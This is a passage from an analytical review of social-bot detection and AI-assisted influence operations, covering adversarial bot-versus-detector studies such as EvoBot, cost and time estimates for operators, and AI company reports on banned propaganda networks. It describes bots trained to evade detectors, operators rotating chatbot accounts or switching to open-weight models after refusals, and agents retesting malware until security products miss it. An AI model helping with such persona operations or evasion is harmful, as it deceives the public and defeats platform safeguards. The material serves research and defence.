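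In *Socialbots on Fire*, Le, Tran-Thanh and Lee (2022) trained a bot against a detector using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The bot chose what to do next and whom to approach, and was rewarded for gaining influential followers and avoiding detection. After every 20 actions, the detector checked ten measures of the bot's activity, such as its number of replies and its ratio of retweets to tweets. The detector's F1 on ordinary bots was about 90%. Still, 98% of the trained bots had not been detected by the time they had gained every available follower, which took about 2,000 actions and therefore about 100 checks.

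The detector never retrained and always used the same ten figures, so a bot that found a blind spot could keep exploiting it. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they left out more complex features based on content and connections. To limit misuse, they also chose not to test their bots on a real public detector.

In *Adversarial Botometer* (Najari, Rafiei and colleagues, 2024), a bot and a detector both learned as they competed. The bot wrote replies, the detector judged from the text alone whether a person had written them, and the bot used the verdicts to improve. Najari and colleagues conclude that the bot learned faster, since its training loss (a measure of error) fell faster than the detector's. This is weak evidence because the two had different tasks and their losses may not be on the same scale.

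They also found that evasive text was harder to detect for some types of bot than for others. However, they had 3,810 tweets from political bots and only 430 from commercial ones, so the amount of training data may explain part of the difference. Their account of the commercial bots is also inconsistent. They report that the detector trained on these bots was the most likely to correctly label the generated text as a bot's, but they conclude that this detector performed worst.

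### EvoBot, round by round

*Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed figures on a contest in which both the bot and the detector keep learning. The bot, EvoBot, is a language model that writes tweets to suit a given profile. The researchers first trained it on tweets by real people, then tested it over four rounds against a detector that used each account's profile, tweets and connections.

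In each round, EvoBot wrote two sets of tweets for each of 1,024 bot accounts drawn at random, with repeats, from a public Twitter dataset. The detector scored how human the account would look with each set, and training pushed EvoBot toward the higher-scoring one. The researchers also trained a new classifier on EvoBot's tweets in every round and averaged it with the earlier ones. The table gives the results for each version of EvoBot against the detector from the same round, averaged over 12 Twitter communities.

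| Rounds completed | F1 of the matching detector |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.851 |
| 1 | 0.792 |
| 2 | 0.652 |
| 3 | 0.558 |
| 4 | 0.550 |

Averaged across all five versions of the detector, including outdated ones, F1 fell from 0.770 against the first version of EvoBot to 0.452 against the last. Against that last version, the original detector scored 0.393 and the newest 0.550, so retraining recovered about a third of what the original detector had lost.

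The original detector scored only 0.424 on the real bots in the dataset, so the first EvoBot was much easier to detect than real bots, and the last one was about as hard. Most of the decline in the detector's score on EvoBot came from EvoBot becoming as hard to detect as real bots, and only a small part came from it becoming harder to detect than they were.

### What the leveling off means

Kong and colleagues take the similar scores in rounds three and four as a sign that the contest was converging. They also prove that, under idealized conditions, such a contest ends when the bot's output is indistinguishable from people's and the best possible detector can only guess. But an F1 of 0.550 is well above guessing, since random labels scored 0.169 on the original data.

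One reason may be that EvoBot changed only the tweets, not the profiles or connections. A detector that ignored tweets still scored 0.350 on the dataset's own bots, so even perfectly human tweets might not have reduced detection to chance.

The plateau could also be due to the training. It appeared in only a single extra round, and Kong and colleagues note that they used fixed settings, a small dataset and few passes through it. A stronger model, or one that could also change the accounts' connections, might have made F1 fall again. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) describes simulated bots with realistic text and social networks. Detectors that examine connections had F1 scores of 60–70% on these bots, compared with 85–95% on older datasets. However, researchers can give simulated bots any connections they choose, while a real operator has to persuade people to follow back.

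In a separate test on individual tweets, the final detector identified only 35% of EvoBot's tweets as written by a bot, while five human judges identified 38%. The detector's stable score therefore does not mean that it had become good enough to use.

### Why rounds are not days

EvoBot's rounds had no waiting time, because the detector scored every draft immediately. An operator practicing on a live platform would have to post each draft, wait for a reaction and replace any accounts the platform removed. Suppose each of K rounds takes n tries, the operator can make s tries a day, and the last verdict arrives d days after the last try. The contest then lasts about

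K × (n / s + d) days.

EvoBot used 2,048 scored drafts in each of its four rounds. The table applies the formula to those numbers, with illustrative values for the other inputs.

| Tries per day | Delay before the verdict | Time for four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | None | 4 days |
| 2,048 | 7 days | 32 days |
| 100 | None | 82 days |
| 100 | 7 days | 110 days |

The same four rounds could take less than a week or almost four months. Immediate blocks, like the ones Instagram's automation services learned from, remove the delay.

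Even these times are probably too short. EvoBot's detector gave every draft a probability, whereas an operator may learn only whether the account survived. If both drafts in a pair survive, or neither does, the operator can't tell which was better. When each draft independently survives with probability p, the two results differ with probability

2p(1 − p).

If 10% of drafts survive, only 18% of pairs are informative, so EvoBot's method would need about 5,700 pairs in each round to get 1,024 informative ones. At 100 drafts a day, the four rounds would take about 15 months, even with immediate verdicts. An operator might well find a more efficient method, but the calculation shows how much the simulation benefits from access to the detector's scores.

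The operator would also lose accounts in failed attempts, about 41,000 in this example. At the 2025 prices that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues collected, replacing them would cost about €530 on X, €3,500 on Facebook and €29,000 on VKontakte. For a government, the larger drawback may be that the failed accounts give the platform a lot of evidence about what the operator is testing.

The platform can also respond between the operator's moves. EvoBot's detector retrained once per round, while Meta's system for choosing responses to scrapers retrains every day. If a round takes the operator 27 days, a system that retrains daily could do so 27 times before the next round.

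An operator who practiced against an accurate copy of the detector would avoid both the delay and the losses. EvoBot's training took about ten hours per community on eight graphics cards. The usefulness of such practice on a platform depends on how closely the copy matches the real detector, which outsiders can't easily check.

The survival figures from Le and colleagues also need converting from actions to days. An account that acts 100 times a day, as Doppelganger's reply accounts did in October 2026, would reach 2,000 actions in 20 days, while one that acts ten times a day would take 200 days. Both figures would describe how long a bot lasts after its training, so neither is an evasion time.

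### How realistic the contests are

The detectors in these four studies used data on behavior, text, profiles or connections. None used IP addresses, phone numbers or the technical traces that bulk registration leaves, so a real platform could still catch a bot that evaded them.

Platforms can also treat repeated testing as a warning sign. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) studied this idea with image classifiers in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. Attackers can fool these classifiers by making many small changes to a picture and checking the result each time. The defense stores each account's recent queries and flags the account when a new query is too similar to them. The service bans flagged accounts, so the researchers measure the difficulty of an attack by how many accounts the attacker loses before succeeding. They also suggest delaying the ban by a random number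 of queries to hide what triggered it. The defense can't detect an attacker who practices on a copy of the classifier, because those queries never reach the service.

Some simulations come closer to a real platform. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network. Programs trained by reinforcement learning ran four influence campaigns among 225 recruited people, 86 of whom actively took part. A detector periodically scanned every account and suspended suspected bots. Each campaign began with five active bots and had 15 in reserve, so it could fail far fewer times than EvoBot, which received more than 8,000 scores per community.

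This experiment ran in real time and penalized the loss of accounts, both of which are needed to measure adaptation in days. But La Gatta and colleagues set out to compare how well people and software spotted the bots, and they found that combining human reports with software predictions worked better than using either alone. The suspension records might also show how soon each campaign became active again, which would be a replacement time, and whether its later accounts lasted longer, which would be evidence of evasion.

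A platform could go further by running the contest on its own systems. *WES* (2020) describes WW, a scaled-down simulation of Facebook in which bots try to break the site's rules. The bots run on the real platform's code, isolated from its users. If these bots received only the feedback that real operators get, Facebook could count how many tries and accounts they needed to get past a new defense.

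### Whether simulated evasions help catch later bots

Training on simulated evasions can make a detector more robust against other simulated evasions. Orenstein (2026), in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, reports attacks that cut the accuracy of detectors based on language models by up to 48%, and a defense combining several models that kept 86% accuracy under strong attack. But real bots may change in ways that no simulation included. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) therefore recommends training detectors on older data and testing them on newer data.

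In *CALEB*, Dialektakis, Dimitriadis and Vakali (2022) trained a classifier on Twitter accounts from a 2011 dataset, then added two synthetic examples for each real one and trained it again. They tested both versions on three later datasets.

| Later dataset | F1 with real examples only | F1 with synthetic examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Gilani, 2017 | 0.536 | 0.556 |
| Varol, 2017 | 0.761 | 0.782 |
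| Cresci, 2018 | 0.569 | 0.628 |

F1 improved by two to six percentage points on all three. The paper's figure of "up to 10%" is the relative improvement on the 2018 data, where accuracy rose from 57% to 63%. A platform that used this classifier to remove accounts would still make many mistakes.

The gain also doesn't clearly show that the simulation predicted how bots would change. The bots in the later datasets are of different types as well as newer. The program that made the synthetic bots learned to produce varied examples that resembled the known ones, with no reward for making them pass as human. The extra variety may have made the classifier rely less on quirks of the 2011 data, which would help it detect unfamiliar bots of any age.

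EvoBot's detector improved too, with its F1 score rising from 0.424 to 0.561 on bots from the original dataset. On two other datasets, the score rose from 0.148 to 0.285 and from 0.237 to 0.343. But those datasets date from 2015 and 2020, and EvoBot's training data dates from 2022, so in both cases Kong and colleagues tested the detector on bots older than those in the training data.

The best evidence that a detector can stay useful for longer comes from outside social media. In *Throwing Darts in the Dark?*, Jan, Hao and colleagues studied 23 million requests to three websites, collected in August 2018, January 2019 and September 2019. They generated synthetic bots to fill gaps between the known bots and ordinary visitors, and found that a classifier trained with them stayed effective for longer. Retraining it required only 1% of the labeled data. These bots had no personas or followers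 to maintain, so the benefit may be smaller or larger for accounts that have to persuade people.

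## What language-model personas have changed

EvoBot generated its own posts, and the people who run real influence operations have been able to automate theirs since chatbots such as ChatGPT became widely available. The language models behind these chatbots can write in the voice of an invented person at almost no cost. But they don't provide the readers a persona needs, or an account that the platform leaves alone.

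### What a model makes cheaper

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) lists the tasks operators had given its models over three months: writing short comments and longer articles in several languages, creating names and biographies for fake accounts, doing research, helping with simple code, translating and proofreading. Without a model, an operator needs staff who can write convincingly in the target audience's language.

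Models also vary their wording. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Kenyan operator who asked Claude, the company's chatbot, for batches of exactly 50 posts that would look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. A detector that searches for copied text would find far fewer matches in such a batch than in 50 copies of one message.

Maintaining a consistent character and answering people in real time used to take a lot of skilled labor. Anthropic found a network aligned with the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group, whose operators shared one AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks). The agent kept permanent files of approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts. The operators had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations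 with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realize that an AI was writing the messages.

An operation can also use a model to reply to its own posts. Neowin's *OpenAI exposes secret propaganda campaigns tied to multiple countries* describes one that did this. The replies made the posts look popular but didn't add any readers.

Operators who use language models still need accounts that look real. An Istanbul technology company used Claude to build software that managed about 1,000 fake X accounts aimed at Malaysian voters. It still had to obtain the accounts, run each one long enough to look real, and keep changing its internet address. Ordinary X accounts cost about a cent each, but one with a history and real followers takes time to build. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped operators with volume and translation but not with their main difficulty,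 getting content in front of people in a way that seemed credible.

### Operations reported from 2023 to 2026

Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described an early network of this kind, which they called fox8, in *Anatomy of an AI-Powered Malicious Social Botnet* (2023). It used 1,140 Twitter accounts to promote cryptocurrency websites. The researchers found it because some accounts had posted refusals in which the chatbot identified itself as an AI language model. An operator who filtered out those posts would have escaped the search.

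OpenAI's May 2024 report covered five influence operations. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates an operation's spread from 1 (a single community on one platform) to 6. In GZERO Media's *Generative influence*, Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University warned against reading too much into one report.

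Law enforcement found the next large case. In July 2024, the Justice Department (2024) announced that it had searched 968 X accounts and seized two domains belonging to a Russian bot farm. The state broadcaster RT had developed the bot farm, and the Federal Security Service ran it. The bot farm used AI to create profiles, many of them posing as Americans. X suspended the accounts that were still active. In its announcement, the department didn't say how many people had seen the accounts' posts or whether the operators came back.

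AI companies have since rated many more operations. The table draws on Anthropic's report and three OpenAI publications, *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The last two rows come from Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

| Operation and origin | Published | Size | Breakout rating |
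|---|---|---|---|
| Stop News, after an earlier ban (Russia) | OpenAI, October 2025 | 106 videos on two channels; main X account had 172 followers | 2 |
| Trolling Stone (several countries) | OpenAI, February 2026 | Facebook Pages with a few hundred followers each | Low 4 |
| No Bell (Russia) | OpenAI, February 2026 | 53 articles under one invented byline | Low 4 |
| Fish Food (Russia) | OpenAI, February 2026 | Linked to a Telegram channel with 1.4 million subscribers | High 3 |
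| Tech and Tariffs (China) | OpenAI, June 2026 | Not given | 1 |
| LKM Company (France) | Anthropic, September 2026 | About 70 websites, 8,913 articles and over 320 X accounts | 2 |
| Election platform for Malaysia (Turkey) | Anthropic, September 2026 | About 1,000 X accounts | 2 |
| Radio Lengo Songo (Russia, in the Central African Republic) | Anthropic, September 2026 | Daily FM broadcasts | 4 |
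| Party propaganda (Bangladesh) | Anthropic, September 2026 | At least 300 false stories | 3 |
| Political posts (Kenya) | Anthropic, September 2026 | Batches of 50 posts | 1 |
| Bogus Bylines (Iran) | Johnson, October 2026 | Seven fake journalists, almost 100 articles | 4 |
| Dark Clark (Russia) | Johnson, October 2026 | A front research center with local employees | 5 |

Several of these cases began with a tip. A lead from Meta started the No Bell investigation, the research project All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to the radio station, and OpenAI warned Anthropic about the Kenyan activity. Anthropic found the Malaysian platform through its own detection systems.

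Operators also use chatbots for office work, which lets an AI company see things that a social network can't. The Russians behind Dark Clark mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to produce campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The reports discussed pay and whom to hire or fire, so OpenAI concluded that the Russians controlled the center. Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that the case revealed more about campaigns not previously attributed to Russia.

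However, the companies see only their own customers' activity, and some requests look innocent by themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translations, that could come from anyone.

### Volume and reach

LKM, a French advertising agency, published articles in about 20 languages. Its operation got a lower rating than Bogus Bylines, an Iranian operation, despite publishing about 90 times as many articles. LKM posted on websites it had invented and amplified the articles through X accounts it had also invented. The Iranians persuaded editors at about a dozen existing outlets to publish their work. One of those outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

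The Iranian articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, at six or seven a month, or about one a month for each fake journalist. A few human writers could have produced that many. ChatGPT probably saved the operators effort and improved their English, but the number of editors willing to accept an article would have limited output more than the time it took to write one.

Dark Clark, the first operation OpenAI has rated 5, relied even less on generated text. The people who produced most of its original material worked for its Social Research Center in Latin America and apparently did not know their employers were Russian. The operators used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and audio scripts. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released a fake recording in which a water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government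 had to deny. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers both this case and the Iranian one. Antoniuk quotes the company's view that the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

The ratings somewhat exaggerate this contrast, because Category 4 on the Breakout Scale is reserved for operations that reach mainstream media. An operation can qualify with an article on a regional news site, even if hardly anyone reads it. The operation Trolling Stone, which defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, was rated a low 4, although its typical Facebook posts drew fewer than ten reactions.

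Fish Food provides a comparison that doesn't depend on the scale. Its operator, who was linked to the Russian propaganda network Rybar, used one prompt to generate seven posts, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most-viewed post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than AI authorship. Six posts are a small sample, and the larger account had about 725 times as many followers but over 2,600 times as many views, so something else probably helped it too. Still, writing quality is unlikely to explain the gap, because all six texts came from the same prompt.

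### How operators respond to AI companies

The shortest dated adaptation interval began in mid-October 2025, when ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found posts from late October with the campaign's hashtag, but none appeared to come from its models.

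The operators therefore needed at most about two weeks to proceed without ChatGPT. This is closest to a replacement time, but for a tool instead of an account. They may not have had to replace anything. The user's other reports describe hundreds of staff and the use of DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese open-weight models that anyone can download and run on their own computers, where no AI company can ban them. If the team already had these models in October, the refusal may have barely delayed it.

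The social networks seem to have caused the campaign more trouble. By the user's account, the networks removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. OpenAI found no YouTube video from the campaign with more than four views, and its most-viewed image on the art site Pixiv had 108. The campaign's first Japanese hashtag was unidiomatic. One YouTube channel used it on 6 November and a more natural version on 18 November. A language model could have fixed the phrase in seconds, so either nobody noticed the mistake at first or the team took a while to approve the change.

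The reported interval is longer for Stop News, a Russian operation that returned to OpenAI. OpenAI first reported the operation in October 2024 and described a second set of banned accounts in October 2025, so the operators replaced their accounts within about a year. They could have done so much sooner, because OpenAI doesn't say when they opened the new accounts.

The operators had also changed their methods within a year. The first version of Stop News used unusually many AI-generated images. In the second, the operators rarely used images and concentrated on text and short videos. VIGINUM, the French agency, wrote that the use of AI images had "fallen drastically" since OpenAI and Meta published their reports. Exposure is a plausible cause, though a general move toward video would also explain the change.

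By January 2025, about three months after the first report, a TikTok channel linked to Stop News was showing an AI-generated newsreader. The clips did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. The operators used ChatGPT to write scripts and, in the most elaborate cases, prompts for another company's video generator, so a ban by one company would interrupt only part of the work.

Other operators spread their work across accounts or companies. The No Bell user asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini. A man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection. He may have had the next account ready whenever Anthropic closed one, but Anthropic gives no dates for individual bans. It expects him to try again and has built detectors based on his behavior.

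Anthropic found the Kenyan operator after OpenAI reported that banned users had returned to its service. This suggests that the operator, or people connected to it, had used both companies' models. The interval is again unknown.

Some operators also try to make generated text look human. In Trolling Stone and No Bell, OpenAI found published articles with the long dashes removed, apparently because readers associate them with AI. On a Ghanaian website, removing the dashes left a garbled sentence.

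OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) reports that the company banned accounts from Russia that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts whose website carried articles under false names. According to Cyber Security News, the investigation started from AI-generated posts. Fortune (2026) found that the institute's site had published nothing before October 2025, so it had been publishing for about ten months when OpenAI announced the ban.

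Chinese operators don't always choose Chinese models, even though using them would keep their work away from American investigators. Both operations in OpenAI's June 2026 report used ChatGPT to write about American technology policy, and one claimed that data centers were raising household electricity bills. OpenAI could not tell why the operators chose ChatGPT. They may have thought its English was better, or not expected anyone to investigate.

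### Recognizing an AI persona

People are poor at recognizing a language model that plays a character. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a program, then decide which was which. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 36% of the time when it had minimal instructions, and 73% of the time when the researchers told it to adopt a particular human persona, which takes very little effort to write.

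Readers on social media probably do worse than the participants, because nobody tells them that one of the people they are talking to is a machine. But they can see an account's age, followers and past posts, which the participants could not.

Software that examines only the text has trouble too. Yang and Menczer found that tools for detecting AI-written text could not separate the fox8 accounts from human ones. In *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, Ferrara traces the problem to GPT-2, a much weaker 2019 model whose output even expert readers found hard to distinguish from human writing. Naushad UzZaman of Blackbird.AI told Dark Reading in 2024 that no reliable detector of generated text existed, and that schools had punished students because of false results.

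Even a perfect detector of AI text would be of limited use to a platform. It would flag the many ordinary people who write posts with a chatbot's help, and it would miss much of Dark Clark's material, which unwitting employees wrote themselves. A platform needs to know who runs an account and whether they are hiding that, which the style of a post rarely reveals.

Operators who use AI still leave other traces. On 11 September 2025, LKM's supposedly independent news sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. The agency had changed the tone for each audience but not staggered the publication times. It had also registered its domains within a ten-week period and hosted all the sites on shared infrastructure, which allowed Anthropic to connect about 70 of them to one customer.

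### Agents that coordinate themselves

LKM's operators could have told their software to publish at different times. A group of AI agents might make such adjustments without being told, as Schroeder and colleagues (2026) warn in the *Science* article *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*. They describe swarms of agents with lasting identities and memories that pursue a common goal, vary their tone, and adjust to people's reactions with little human supervision. These swarms could test many messages at once and keep whichever worked best. If so, operators would adapt continuously instead of in separate rounds.

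*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando et al., 2025) describes a simulated social network in which agents with a shared political goal operated alongside ordinary simulated users. The agents coordinated nearly as much when they were only told which others were on their side as when they could discuss and vote on a strategy. But they also repeated one another's messages and amplified them at similar times, which are the patterns that group-detection methods look for. The simulation had no platform removing accounts, so it can't show whether the agents would have learned to hide those patterns.

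The operations in Anthropic's report had some features of a swarm, but people still directed them. The shared agent in the Iranian opposition network could produce content without a person guiding each session, but a committee and several managers reviewed the work. The Bangladeshi operation ran with little supervision, using a program that requested fixed batches of headlines and stories. As far as Anthropic describes it, the operation did not learn from removals.

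Anthropic did find automated evasion in another field. A group that it links to Russian espionage used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware, and to rewrite and retest the malware until none of them did. Anthropic concludes that, at least in theory, attackers like this could get around new detections faster than defenders can develop them.

An influence operator would find this harder to copy. Malware developers can check whether known security products flag their software before they use it, but the operator of a fake persona usually has to test it on the live platform. The espionage case shows that agents can already do the technical work of a rapid adaptation cycle if they get quick, clear feedback.

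### Does AI make adaptation faster?

Language models clearly shorten some steps of adaptation. An operator can use one to rewrite a thousand posts, invent new personas or add a language within hours, so detectors that depend on repeated wording, clumsy translation or a familiar type of persona should become outdated sooner. LKM's operation covered six continents and would have needed a large multilingual staff without a model.

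But many operators were already fast. In 2013, merchants delivered most orders of fake Twitter accounts within a day, and in 2024, Doppelganger replaced some of its seized websites within a day. A language model saves almost no writing time when an operator reuses its old material.

Other steps take a set amount of calendar time. Suppose an operator wants 100 personas, each with six months of history at three posts a day. People would need 1,800 hours to write those 54,000 posts at two minutes each, and a model could save nearly all of that labor. The accounts would still need six months to build up the history, because the platform records when each post appears. But the operator could use the saved labor to prepare far more personas in parallel, and so have more ready when the platform removed the first set. AI could therefore reduce replacement time in the long run, even though no single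 persona would be ready sooner.

The Chinese operators in OpenAI's June 2026 report planned along these lines. In work reports written with ChatGPT's help, they recommended personas with ordinary daily lives, backup accounts, and enough separation between accounts to keep Facebook from noticing coordination. OpenAI doesn't report how well the plan worked on Facebook. On X, most of the posts it found from the two operations got little or no response.

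Nimmo's argument about distribution has held up well since 2024. Anthropic found that most of the content in its cases drew little or no genuine engagement, and that the widest real audiences came through state media, including radio and television. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but considers it an open question whether those campaigns change public opinion.

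The companies stopped several operations early, though, which may partly explain the low engagement. Their reports also leave out operators who ran open-weight models and were never caught. View counts don't measure how quickly operators learn to evade detection, because a persona can evade every detector and still have no readers. Measuring that would require comparing the same operator's recovery times before and after it began using a model, which none of these reports does.

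## How long defenders take to find, remove and share

How much an operator's recovery time matters depends on how long the defender takes. An operator who needs two weeks to replace accounts is out of action most of the time if the platform finds new ones within a day, but is hardly interrupted if the platform takes a year. The defender's delays are the detection lag, the time from discovery to removal, and the time other platforms take to act on the same network.

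### From first activity to discovery

Few reports give both a start date and an end date, and the table draws on four that do. Facebook (2018) covers the 32 Pages and accounts it removed that July, and Facebook's *Taking Down More Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* (2018) covers three sets from Iran it removed in August. Meta's *First Half 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes networks it removed in the last quarter of 2025. Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* examines accounts on X that Meta exposed in 2023.

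| Operation | First known account or activity | End of the interval | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian set focused on the Middle East | 2011 | Discovered August 2017 | About 6 years |
| Liberty Front Press (Iran) | 2013 | Tip from FireEye, July 2018 | About 5 years |
| Related Iranian set | 2016 | Found by August 2018 | About 2 years |
| "Resisters" and other US protest Pages | March 2017 | Identified mid-July 2018 | 16 months |
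| Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan | 2022 | Removed late 2025 | About 3 to 4 years |
| Ruposters (Russia) | Early 2025 | Removed late 2025 | 6 to 12 months |
| Russian network aimed at Africa | August 2025 | Removed late 2025 | 1 to 5 months |
| Chinese accounts on X (65 of 85) | April to September 2023 | Named by Meta, November 2023 | 2 to 8 months |

The eight cases range from a few months to about six years. A median would be misleadingly precise with so few cases, especially since Facebook announced four of them within three weeks in 2018.

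The table also can't show whether detection has become faster. An operation that began in August 2025 could appear in a report on late 2025 only if Meta found it within five months. Any that Meta missed will appear in later reports with longer lags, or never. The 2018 cases are instead biased toward long lags, because Facebook had only recently begun looking hard for such networks and was finding activity that went back years.

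The lag also depends on the platform. Meta says it caught one Iranian network in its infancy. The network's 294 Instagram accounts had about 41,000 followers but, Meta says, negligible engagement from real communities. Meta believes the operation began on X in 2024, which would mean it had been running for nine months to two years when Meta removed it.

*Trends in Online Foreign Influence Efforts* (Alizadeh, Martin and Shapiro, 2019) covers a larger set of cases, with 53 foreign efforts since 2014 that lasted a mean of 2.2 years. Those durations don't measure how long defenders took to find the efforts, because an effort can continue long after its discovery, as Doppelganger did, or end before anyone notices it.

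Studies of individual accounts have a similar problem, because Twitter did not publish suspension dates. *How does Twitter account moderation work?* (Pierri et al., 2022) used each account's last appearance instead. It found that Twitter suspended newly created accounts significantly earlier than old ones, both in discussions of the war in Ukraine and around the 2022 French election, which would give operators another reason to buy aged accounts. Using the last appearance is risky, though, because an account may have stopped posting before it was suspended. The black-market accounts in *Characterizing Retweet Bots* (2021) stayed active for between six months and two and a half years, and for those that Twitter suspended, the researchers couldn't tell whether the suspension had ended the activity or came later.

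### From discovery to removal

Facebook took from two weeks to more than a year to remove networks it knew about. It removed the "Resisters" Pages about two weeks after identifying the first of them, and Liberty Front Press three to seven weeks after FireEye's tip. The Iranian network with accounts dating from 2011 stayed up for a year after Facebook discovered it. About 813,000 accounts followed its Pages, and it ran its last advertisement in April 2018, about eight months after the discovery.

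Facebook may have spent part of that year waiting deliberately, as Greene described. It wrote that it had investigated some campaigns for many months, partly to coordinate with police. Greene's team could remove amateurs quickly because it expected to find them again. Waiting may not explain the whole year, though. Facebook expanded its investigation of the 2011 set only in July 2018, as it stepped up its work before the US midterms, which suggests the case had been a low priority until then.

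Attribution seems to delay public statements more than removals. Stamos listed four kinds of evidence that Facebook considered: political motive, coordination between groups, shared methods, and technical traces. The company would not comment on motive and would not name anyone based on methods alone. It removed the "Resisters" network without naming an operator, and Stamos pointed out that its rules did not require one. Facebook tied the Liberty Front Press network to Iranian state media in 2018, but did not attribute the wider operation to the International Union of Virtual Media, a propaganda group under US sanctions, until Meta's *Second - Third Quarter Adversarial Threat Report* (2025). It kept removing the operation's accounts during those seven years.

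Legal questions can add steps to a removal. Facebook briefed the US Treasury and State Departments about the Iranian accounts because some had bought advertisements despite sanctions. It didn't say whether this delayed taking the accounts down.

The risk of removing legitimate activity is a better-documented reason for caution. The "Resisters" Page had created an event for a counter-protest in Washington, and five legitimate Pages had joined as hosts. About 2,600 people were interested, and more than 600 said they would attend. Facebook deleted the event, and Gizmodo (2018) quoted a local activist who said that he and dozens of others had been organizing the protest themselves. In 2025 Meta revised its policy so that real communities drawn into an operation could stay online. This is fairer to those communities, but investigators then have to distinguish the people who were deceived from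 those running the operation.

The longest delays happened because defenders gave cases low priority. Sophie Zhang, then a data scientist at Facebook, alerted managers in August 2019 to a harassment campaign run by Azerbaijan's ruling party. Facebook took 14 months, until October 2020, to remove more than 8,000 accounts and Pages, and the campaign was back within six months, according to a Guardian investigation carried by Taipei Times (2021). Zhang also told a British parliamentary committee about fake support for the president of Honduras. Facebook took nine months to start investigating that campaign and eleven and a half months to remove it, Storyfa reported.

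Global Voices' *How Azerbaijan's government abused Facebook's loopholes—for years* (2021) summarizes the Guardian's explanation that Facebook prioritized cases involving the United States, its adversaries or international media attention. In Azerbaijan, the operator returned in less than half the time Facebook had taken to act on an internal warning.

### From one platform to the next

A platform that finds a network usually sees only part of it. Nimmo and Hutchins note that companies tend to see more of an operation's technical infrastructure, while outside researchers can follow its behavior across many sites. Privacy rules and information-sharing agreements limit how much detail companies and researchers can exchange.

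Public reports avoid some of these limits, but other companies don't always act on them. Meta's report for the second quarter of 2023 listed hundreds of domains and accounts on 16 platforms. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, part of the German Marshall Fund, checked the accounts a week later. Reddit had removed 95% of its 62 listed accounts, TikTok 62%, Medium 40% of its 50, and X 10% of its 48. Eleven platforms had removed nothing. Most of these accounts had very small audiences, so other companies may reasonably have had more urgent work, but Reddit's result shows that a week can be enough to remove nearly all the accounts listed for a platform.

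Meta's next report, on 30 November 2023, named 90 accounts on X: 85 from China, three from Iran and two from Russia. By 16 February 2024, 78 days later, X had removed four. *Chinese propaganda accounts found by Meta still flourish on X* (Menn, Schaffer and colleagues, 2024) reported the delay in The Washington Post that day. About 12 days after the article, X suspended 81 of the remaining 86.

The Stanford researchers' figures imply that all 81 were Chinese. Three Iranian accounts, one Russian account and one Chinese account were still active on 25 April, almost five months after Meta named them. X had evidently been able to act within two weeks, and the removals fit the headline better than Meta's list. TikTok, likewise, had removed some of the Chinese accounts in the earlier report only after The Guardian asked about them.

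The Stanford team also found 21 accounts on X that appeared to belong to the Chinese network but were not on Meta's list. X suspended 11 of them at about the same time as the listed accounts, and the other 10 remained. A platform can therefore remove every account on a shared list and still leave part of the network in place.

The researchers found Russian brands on TikTok and Telegram that had lost little when other platforms removed them. People's Press, which X had removed, had 13,200 followers on a TikTok account that seemed to replace an earlier one. Military Wave had only 54 followers on X but more than 31,000 subscribers on Telegram.

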